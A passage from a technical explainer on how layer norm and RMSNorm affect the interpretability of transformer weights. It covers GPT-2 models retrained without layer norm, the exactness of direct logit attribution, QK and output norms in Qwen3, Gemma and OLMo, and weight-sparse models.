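| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

The paper reports larger gaps in loss on the filtered Pile, from 0.025 to 0.096, because it compares each model without layer norm to the best alternative, which on this text is the original model. Part of the gap comes from fine-tuning rather than from removing layer norm. In GPT-2 large, fine-tuning alone raised the loss by 0.073, and removing layer norm added 0.009.

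More training did not close the gap to the controls, so layer norm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit. The 2025 paper compares the models by loss and gives no benchmark accuracies. Baroni and colleagues added standard benchmarks for a 2026 conference version and say the models' performance closely matches that of the originals.

### Rare texts that break GPT-2 XL

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer norm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three texts out of 10,000. All three contain tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the training data, and the loss on single tokens ran into the millions. On the other texts, the model did about as well as the original.

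A final layer norm makes such losses nearly impossible. GPT-2 XL has d = 1,600, so normalization gives the last residual vector a length of √1,600 = 40 before the model applies γ and β, which limits how far apart the logits can be. Without this normalization, an unusually long vector reaches the unembedding at its full length.

In all three texts, the loss also stayed extremely high for the tokens that followed. Attention could explain this, since a head that copies from a token with a very long residual vector no longer shrinks that vector first. Layer norm's division therefore protects the model from unfamiliar inputs, but this protection has little effect on the average loss over ordinary text.

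### Why the values were harder than the queries and keys

Heimersheim separated the QK inputs from the V inputs because fixing the scale of the values seemed to disturb the model more. Training was more stable when the scale was fixed for the queries and keys first and the values later. Only the values needed special treatment for end-of-text tokens.

The larger models showed the same difference in stability. Exploding gradients occurred most often while Baroni and colleagues were removing the layer norms on the V inputs. In some runs they could remove the QK layer norms from all layers at once, and likewise the MLP layer norms, but they always had to remove the V layer norms one at a time. The loss spikes, however, were small for both attention inputs and largest for the MLPs.

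Baroni and colleagues suspect that the failures came from a mismatch between the fixed scale and the real one. The equations for a head suggest why such a mismatch would do more damage through the values than through the attention scores. However wrong the scores are, the softmax produces weights that sum to one, so the head's output remains an average of its values. The softmax doesn't limit errors in the scale of the values themselves, as the first token in GPT-2 medium showed.

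So the easy removal of the QK layer norms is also weak evidence about attention patterns. A wrong scale can move most of a head's attention from one token to another without making the output unusually large, and further training can then compensate. Fixing only the QK scales or only the V scales in the original model, without training, would measure the sensitivity of each directly, but neither paper reports doing this.

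### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component raises or lowers a token's logit, excluding any effect through later layers. It divides the component's output by the scale measured at the final layer norm, keeping this scale frozen, then applies the unembedding. Calculating the true direct effect requires subtracting the component from the last residual vector, recalculating σ(x), and taking the difference between the logits before and after.

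Baroni and colleagues compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. They divided the average absolute error by the average size of the direct effect.

| GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
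| Without layer norm | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero is guaranteed because the two calculations are algebraically identical when the divisor is fixed. The 49% is more informative, and it seems surprisingly large for components that are each a small part of the residual stream.

This can happen because freezing the scale causes an error of (g − 1)(s − s_c), where s is the logit without its constant part from β, s_c is the credit given to the component, and g is again the factor by which removing the component changes the gain. The error therefore depends on the rest of the logit, s − s_c, which can be far larger than the component's own contribution.

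Suppose the logit is 20 and 0.2 of it is credited to a head. If the head's output is uncorrelated with the rest and accounts for 1% of the variance, g is 1.005. The direct effect is then 20 − 1.005 × 19.8 = 0.10, which is half the credited amount, though the gain changed by only 0.5%.

The error is much smaller for the difference between two logits. If a competing token has a logit of 17 and the head contributes nothing to it, the difference is 3, and the head's direct effect on that difference is 3 − 1.005 × 2.8 = 0.186. The 0.2 credited to the head is within 8% of the correct value. The 49% figure probably overstates the error in studies that attribute logit differences. It also can't be used to estimate the error for attention scores, because two keys have separate scales.

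### Attribution patching does not improve

Baroni and colleagues expected layer norm to be a major source of error in attribution patching, because layer norm's gradients leave out any part of a change parallel to the residual vector.

They tested the original, control and retrained versions of GPT-2 small on 480 prompts for the name-completion task. At each layer and position, they replaced the whole residual vector before the block and compared the estimated effect with the one from activation patching. They then summed the absolute errors over positions and calculated how much smaller the total was without layer norm than in the control. This reduction averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were slightly worse without layer norm, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between layers.

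The result shows that removing layer norm is not enough to make attribution patching accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of the errors. This fits Kramár and colleagues' finding that attribution patching misses important queries and keys when the softmax is saturated.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate how much layer norm contributes to the error in the original model. Without layer norm's division, a longer residual vector produces larger attention scores and larger inputs to the MLPs. This may make the softmax and the MLPs' activation function harder to approximate, which could offset an improvement from removing layer norm. Errors from different sources can also partly cancel, so removing one source may not reduce the total.

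A cleaner test would keep the original weights and hold σ(x) at its measured values in both activation patching and attribution patching. Any remaining error would then come from the other nonlinearities. The published test also covers only one task in the smallest model. It replaces a whole residual vector, which is a large change, so layer norm's share of the error could differ when a researcher replaces a single head's output.

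### A function that depends on the token scale

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP write large vectors that have little direct effect on which token the model favors. These vectors raise σ(x) at the final layer norm, which shrinks the logits and makes the prediction less confident. Similarly, a vector that an attention head doesn't read flattens the head's attention by raising σ(x) at the layer norm before it. The model thus uses layer norm's per-token scale to control its confidence, which it can't do with a fixed scale.

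Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model retrained without layer norm, the same replacement changed neither. That model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original.

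The same three neurons stood out in the weights of both models, although they had lost their function in the model without layer norm. A component may therefore not do the same thing after layer norm is removed, even if its weights are similar.

Losing these neurons does not fully explain the effect of removing layer norm. Disabling the top three in the GPT-2 small control gave it the same entropy as the model without layer norm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues also report that the neurons' effect on confidence was about a tenth as strong in GPT-2 XL, and in the opposite direction.

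### Do the original heads work the same way?

Heimersheim argues that because GPT-2 adapts so easily, treating layer norm as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", but adds in a footnote that the model does not work at all with a linear replacement until it is trained further.

That condition matters for reading heads because an average scale could misdescribe what GPT-2's heads did before retraining, even though the losses show that the model can learn to do without the division. In the two-key example, keys A and B had raw QK readings of 12 and 8 but actual scores of 2 and 4, so an average scale put them in the wrong order. Retraining with an average scale of 2 could restore those scores by changing the raw readings to 8 for A and 16 for B, since dividing both by 4 gives 2 and 4. The new QK matrix would then be correct for the retrained model, but the original matrix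 would still rank the keys in the wrong order.

Retraining also makes the token scales more equal, so the assumption that one average scale fits every token is closer to true in the retrained model than in the original.

GPT-2 collapses when every layer norm is fixed at once without retraining, but this doesn't show that the folded weights misstate what each head does. Errors build up through the 12 layers, so a particular head might have nearly the right attention pattern if only its own scale were fixed. Measuring that would require fixing the scale for one head at a time in the original model and comparing its attention before and after.

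Neither Heimersheim's paper nor the 2025 paper compares attention patterns head by head, either in this way or between the original and retrained models. Their only attention statistic is the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, that share fell by a net of about 38 of the model's 384 heads, but this doesn't show which heads changed or where else they attend. A full comparison would also need the fine-tuned control, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's internals too, for example by weakening the confidence neurons.

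Attribution patching on the name-completion task gave much the same layer-by-layer results in all three versions of GPT-2 small. This suggests that the information takes a similar route through the model, though it could still pass through different heads. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the retrained models as substitutes for the originals, and Heimersheim leaves open whether findings would transfer. Both also propose studying the retrained models in their own right, which avoids the problem because a researcher can read their heads exactly.

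### Larger and newer models

All the completed removals are in GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to the Pythia models but ran out of time to finish. Their 2026 slides still list generalization beyond GPT-2 XL as a question for follow-up research. None of the experiments used a model with RMSNorm, such as Llama.

Baroni and colleagues have narrowed their claims since the first version of their paper. In July 2025, they concluded that layer norm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the 2026 version, they say only that it is not essential for comparable performance "in these models", and the title now refers to "Small Transformers".

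Larger models can work without dividing by a token scale, as the 7-billion-parameter model with an S-shaped function in place of RMSNorm shows. But that model was trained without the division from the start, and folding could not make its QK and OV matrices exact because the replacement function is nonlinear.

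## Models that normalize queries, keys or outputs

GPT-2 and Llama normalize the residual vector once before each attention layer, and the equations so far assume this design. Many newer open models also normalize the queries and keys, the output of the attention layer, or both. Developers add these norms mainly to keep training stable, because attention scores can otherwise grow until the softmax saturates. Each extra norm adds a division that can't be folded into a fixed matrix, but a norm on the queries and keys also removes the token scale σ(x) from the attention scores.

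### Where recent models put their norms

| Model | Attention input | Queries and keys | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team removed Qwen2's query, key and value biases when it added the inner norm. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has no biases and normalizes the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs instead of their inputs. In Gemma 3, the norm on queries and keys replaces Gemma 2's cap on attention scores, and the architecture section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions no biases. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists norms in the same three places. The formulas below assume no biases, so anyone applying them to Gemma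 4 should first check the released weights for bias parameters.

Some models also store the norm's weight as its difference from 1. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives Gemma 2's weight as 1 + γ, where γ is the stored number. If the stored value is 0.2, the correct multiplier is 1.2, and folding in 0.2 instead would shrink the corresponding weight column to a sixth of its correct size. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) uses the same convention for queries and keys, and attributes it to Qwen3-Next.

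### How the token scale cancels

Take a head that reads the residual stream through an RMSNorm. Its query projection is W̃_Q x_i / σ_i, with W̃_Q = W_Q diag(γ). The inner RMSNorm then acts on this vector, with its own learned weight γ_Q. We write ρ_i for the root mean square of W̃_Q x_i and call it the query's "projected scale". The query is then

q_i = diag(γ_Q) (W̃_Q x_i / σ_i) / (ρ_i / σ_i) = diag(γ_Q) W̃_Q x_i / ρ_i.

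The same happens to the key, whose projected scale we write as κ_j. Without rotary encoding, the score is

√d_h s_ij = x_iᵀ W̃_Qᵀ diag(γ_Q) diag(γ_K) W̃_K x_j / (ρ_i κ_j).

If every entry of γ_Q and γ_K is 1, the score is √d_h times the cosine of the angle between the two projections. For d_h = 128, it stays between −11.3 and 11.3. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced the technique in this cosine form, for machine translation.

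The cancellation is exact except for the constant ε in the inner norm, which changes the query's divisor from ρ_i to √(ρ_i² + εσ_i²). *ArchSpace* (2026) lists ε = 0.000001 for OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5. If the projection entering the inner norm has a root mean square of 0.1, that ε shortens the query by 0.005%. The reduction reaches 29% only if the root mean square falls to 0.001.

A query bias would also prevent the cancellation. The inner norm would then receive W̃_Q x_i / σ_i + b_Q, and σ_i would determine how much of the query's direction comes from the residual vector rather than the bias.

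### What the QK matrix still determines

We return to the two keys with raw QK readings of 12 and 8, now including γ_Q and γ_K. The token scales are still 2 for the query, 3 for A and 1 for B. Suppose the projected scales are 2 for the query, 1.5 for A and 2 for B.

| Divisors | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 98% |
| Token scales | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Projected scales | 4 | 2 | 88% |

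Only the last row is correct for a model with an inner norm. For such a model, the GPT-2 formula gives the wrong key order even if σ(x) is measured carefully.

A write that the head doesn't read can no longer flatten its attention, because such a write changes σ_i but not ρ_i. A write can still flatten attention if the query matrix reads it and neither key matches it. If such a write doubles ρ_i to 4, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and attention to A falls to 73%. The first token's unusually long vector also no longer affects the scores through its length, since a vector ten times as long has a projected scale ten times as large.

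Normalizing queries and keys makes vocabulary tables easier to build. A stand-in for a residual vector only needs the right direction, because the head removes its length. Anything the context adds in directions that the query and key matrices map to zero also has no effect on the score.

However, the score is no longer bilinear in the two residual vectors. Doubling x_i leaves the score unchanged, and the scores of two vectors don't add up to the score of their sum. A researcher can still split a measured score among earlier components by holding ρ_i and κ_j fixed. These divisors differ from head to head, while in GPT-2 all heads in a layer share one σ(x) at each position.

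The overall size of the QK matrix has no meaning in such a model. Multiplying W_Q by 10 multiplies every raw reading by 10 and changes no score. The matrix gives the directions that a head compares and the sign of each score, but not how sharply the head attends. It doesn't even determine the order of two keys, because their projected scales depend on a second matrix:

κ_j² = x_jᵀ W̃_Kᵀ W̃_K x_j / d_h.

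In GPT-2, an invertible matrix can cancel between the queries and keys, leaving the attention scores unchanged. In a model that normalizes queries and keys, the same matrix generally changes their projected scales, and therefore the scores. TransformerLens has an optional step that chooses new factors for the QK matrix. This step relies on the cancellation, so it would change the attention of such a model.

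There is evidence that standard attention heads depend on differences in key length, which the inner norm removes. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, swapped key lengths between texts while keeping each key's direction and position. In models with 190 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention but only by 0.00012 with normalized queries and keys. The increase with normalization is close to zero by design, since normalized keys differ in length only through γ_K. Still, models seem able to do without differences in key length, since at 7 billion parameters the validation loss was 2.89 with standard attention and 2.90 with the inner norms.

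Tao and colleagues also describe QUEST, a design that normalizes only the keys. The query's token scale still controls how sharp the attention is, but the keys' token scales can't change how the keys rank. Their own proposal, QK-MAP, computes queries and keys from sines and cosines of linear readings of the input. It had the lowest loss at every size they tested. However, its QK matrix doesn't act on residual vectors, so folding wouldn't make that matrix readable.

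### One norm per head or one per layer

The derivation above assumes that each head normalizes its own query. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how architecture affects performance on long texts, notes that many models instead normalize the queries of all heads as one long vector before splitting it. The token scale still cancels, but every head's query is divided by the same number, the root mean square of the heads' individual projected scales.

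Suppose a layer has two heads, both with a projected query scale of 2, so their shared divisor is also 2. If an earlier component raises the second head's projected scale to 6, the divisor becomes √((4 + 36)/2) ≈ 4.5, and all the first head's scores shrink by more than half. In this design, a component can flatten one head's attention without affecting that head's projected query, by increasing the projected query of another head in the layer.

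The length of the stored weight doesn't always show which version a model uses, but the model's code does. A weight with d_h entries must belong to a norm on single heads, but a longer one could belong to a norm on the whole layer or contain separate weights for each head.

### The values keep the token scale

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 don't apply the inner norm to the values, so a head still weights each source token's residual vector by a_ij/σ_j. In the example, A gets 7 times as much attention as B, but its vector gets only 2.5 times the weight in the output because its token scale is three times as large. A researcher interpreting the outputs of these models needs σ(x) even though the attention pattern doesn't depend on it.

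OLMo 2 has no norm on the attention input, so its values are W_V x_j and there is no γ to fold into W_Q, W_K or W_V. The attention weight is the only scalar that multiplies each residual vector, so a token with a longer vector contributes more at the same attention weight.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes software for running language models on ordinary processors, with an option to apply RMSNorm without a learned weight to each value vector, which would cancel σ_j from the values too. Gemma 4's larger models reuse keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text. In those layers, σ_j cancels from the values if the model copies the key after its norm, but not if it copies the key projection before the norm.

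### Inner norm weights and rotary encoding

Without rotary encoding, diag(γ_Q) and diag(γ_K) stand next to each other in the score, so we can multiply them together and put the result on either side. With rotary encoding, the model first multiplies by these weights and then rotates. The top of the fraction becomes

x_iᵀ W̃_Qᵀ diag(γ_Q) R diag(γ_K) W̃_K x_j.

Moving γ_K to the query side would require swapping its order with R. Suppose one pair of rotated coordinates has key weights a and b. Multiplying by the weights and then rotating by an angle φ gives the matrix

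[a cos φ, −b sin φ; a sin φ, b cos φ],

while rotating first gives

[a cos φ, −a sin φ; b sin φ, b cos φ].

The two orders agree at every angle only if a = b, and training doesn't enforce this. For example, with the key (1, 1), weights of 2 and 1, and a quarter turn, weighting first gives (2, 1), which rotates to (−1, 2). Rotating first gives (−1, 1), which the weights change to (−2, 1). The dot product with the query (1, 1) is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

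We can still build an exact matrix for the numerator by keeping γ_Q and γ_K on their own sides of R. As in any model with rotary encoding, this matrix is different for each distance between tokens. We must compute the projected scales from the projections before applying γ_Q and γ_K. If someone folded weights of 2 and 1 into W_Q and left the inner norm running, a projection of (1, 1) would come out as (1.26, 0.63) instead of (2, 1).

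Some layers avoid part of the problem because they rotate few coordinates or none. In the layers of Gemma 4 that attend to the whole text, only a quarter of the coordinate pairs rotate. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter version has 512 entries per head in those layers. The inner weights of the 384 unrotated entries can therefore move freely. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with inner norms whose global layers have no position encoding, so all the inner weights in those layers can move freely.

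Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, used the same algebra to save memory. Their models store a short vector for each token and compute most of each key from it without rotation. For this part of the key, they move the norm's learned weight to the query side. The divisor can't be moved, so they store it as one number per token and group of heads. In exact arithmetic, the scores are identical to those from the full keys. The small rotated part of the key has its own norm, so each score is the sum of two terms with separate divisors.

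### A norm after the attention layer

Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 normalize the sum of the heads' outputs before adding it to the residual stream. We write o_i^h for the output of head h at position i, and r_i for the root mean square of the sum over heads. Head h then adds

diag(γ_O) o_i^h / r_i

to the stream, where γ_O is the learned weight of this norm. All the heads in the layer share r_i. For a Gemma head, substituting the earlier formula for the output gives

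Σ_j a_ij diag(γ_O) W̃_OV x_j / (σ_j r_i),

with one divisor for the source token and another for the destination. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* derives the same two divisors for Gemma 2.

The table shows two heads in a model with d = 4 and every entry of γ_O equal to 1. At the start, head 1 writes (3, 0, 0, 0) and head 2 writes (0, 4, 0, 0). Each number in the table is the only nonzero entry of a head's output.

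| Case | Head 1, before | Head 2, before | r_i | Head 1, after | Head 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Head 2 removed | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Head 1's OV matrix doubled | 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Both OV matrices doubled | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Head 2 writes −2 in head 1's direction | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 6 | −4 |

Head 1's OV matrix is the same in the first, second and last rows, but the head's contribution ranges from 1.2 to 6. Doubling that matrix raises the contribution by only 39%, and doubling both heads' OV matrices leaves it unchanged. The size of a head's OV matrix therefore isn't enough to predict how much the head writes. Only its size relative to the other heads' OV matrices in the layer matters, and the contribution also depends on whether the heads' outputs reinforce or cancel each other.

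The effect shown in the second row also changes the results of ablation experiments. Removing head 2 makes head 1 write 67% more in the same layer, before any later component has responded. So part of the measured effect of removing a head comes from strengthening the other heads in its layer.

Heads at the same position are easier to compare because they share r_i. Their outputs before the norm are in the right proportion as long as the researcher multiplies them by γ_O. A composition score should also include γ_O, so the earlier head's matrix should be diag(γ_O) W̃_OV.

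The layer as a whole can't write a short vector, because its normalized output always has length √d before γ_O is applied, apart from the effect of ε. A head that attends to a sink can reduce its own share of the output but not the output's total length. Sinks still form, as they did in the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with a second norm on each block's output.

### How current tools and papers treat these norms

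TransformerLens' documentation lists no weight-processing step for γ_Q, γ_K or γ_O. Multiplying the processed W_Q and W_K of a Qwen3 head therefore leaves out γ_Q and γ_K as well as both projected scales, and an OV matrix for Gemma 3 lacks γ_O.

Leaving out the output norm can cause large errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output of OLMo models among heads to study how they refuse harmful requests. A check that should give 1 gave 3.05 without the norm, and 0.9999 after each head's output was multiplied by γ_O/r_i. Llama 3.1, which has no output norm, gave 1.0008 without correction. The paper calls this correction a fold, but r_i is a frozen scale, taken from a particular token in a particular text. The paper's main patching result was identical with and without the correction, because patching runs the model's real norms.

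### Models built to be read from their weights

A few designs make folding simpler. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) uses RMSNorm without learned weights and has no biases, so there is nothing to fold, although every RMSNorm still divides its input by its root mean square.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, down to about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, which leaves connections that a person can trace. They replaced GPT-2's layer norm with RMSNorm, partly so that they could fold the norm weights into the attention layers and MLPs without changing how many weights are nonzero.

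Layer norm would not allow this, because centering can make zero entries nonzero. For example, multiplying the row (3, 0, 0, 1) by γ = (1, 2, 1, 0.5) gives (3, 0, 0, 0.5), which still has two nonzero entries. Centering that row gives (2.125, −0.875, −0.875, −0.375), where all four entries are nonzero. Most of these models also have no position encoding, so rotation doesn't complicate the QK matrix.

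The division by σ(x) remains, and Gao and colleagues handle it by defining each circuit's inputs after the norm. One circuit closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. A head in layer 10 finds the opening mark with one query–key channel and copies a value that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and dividing that value by a positive scale can't change its sign.

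The token scale could matter more in a circuit that counts nested brackets, because the size of a number carries the information. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text and writes the result to a single residual channel, and a later head compares it with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model made this error. But the later head reads the channel after the norm, so other writes at the same position could also push the signal below the threshold.

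Gao and colleagues had to account for the scale directly when they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one. To convert changes in the sparse model's normalized inputs into changes in the ordinary model's activations, they corrected the linking weights by a ratio of root mean squares averaged over a dataset. This average may be wrong for unusual tokens. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so the approach is currently limited to small models.
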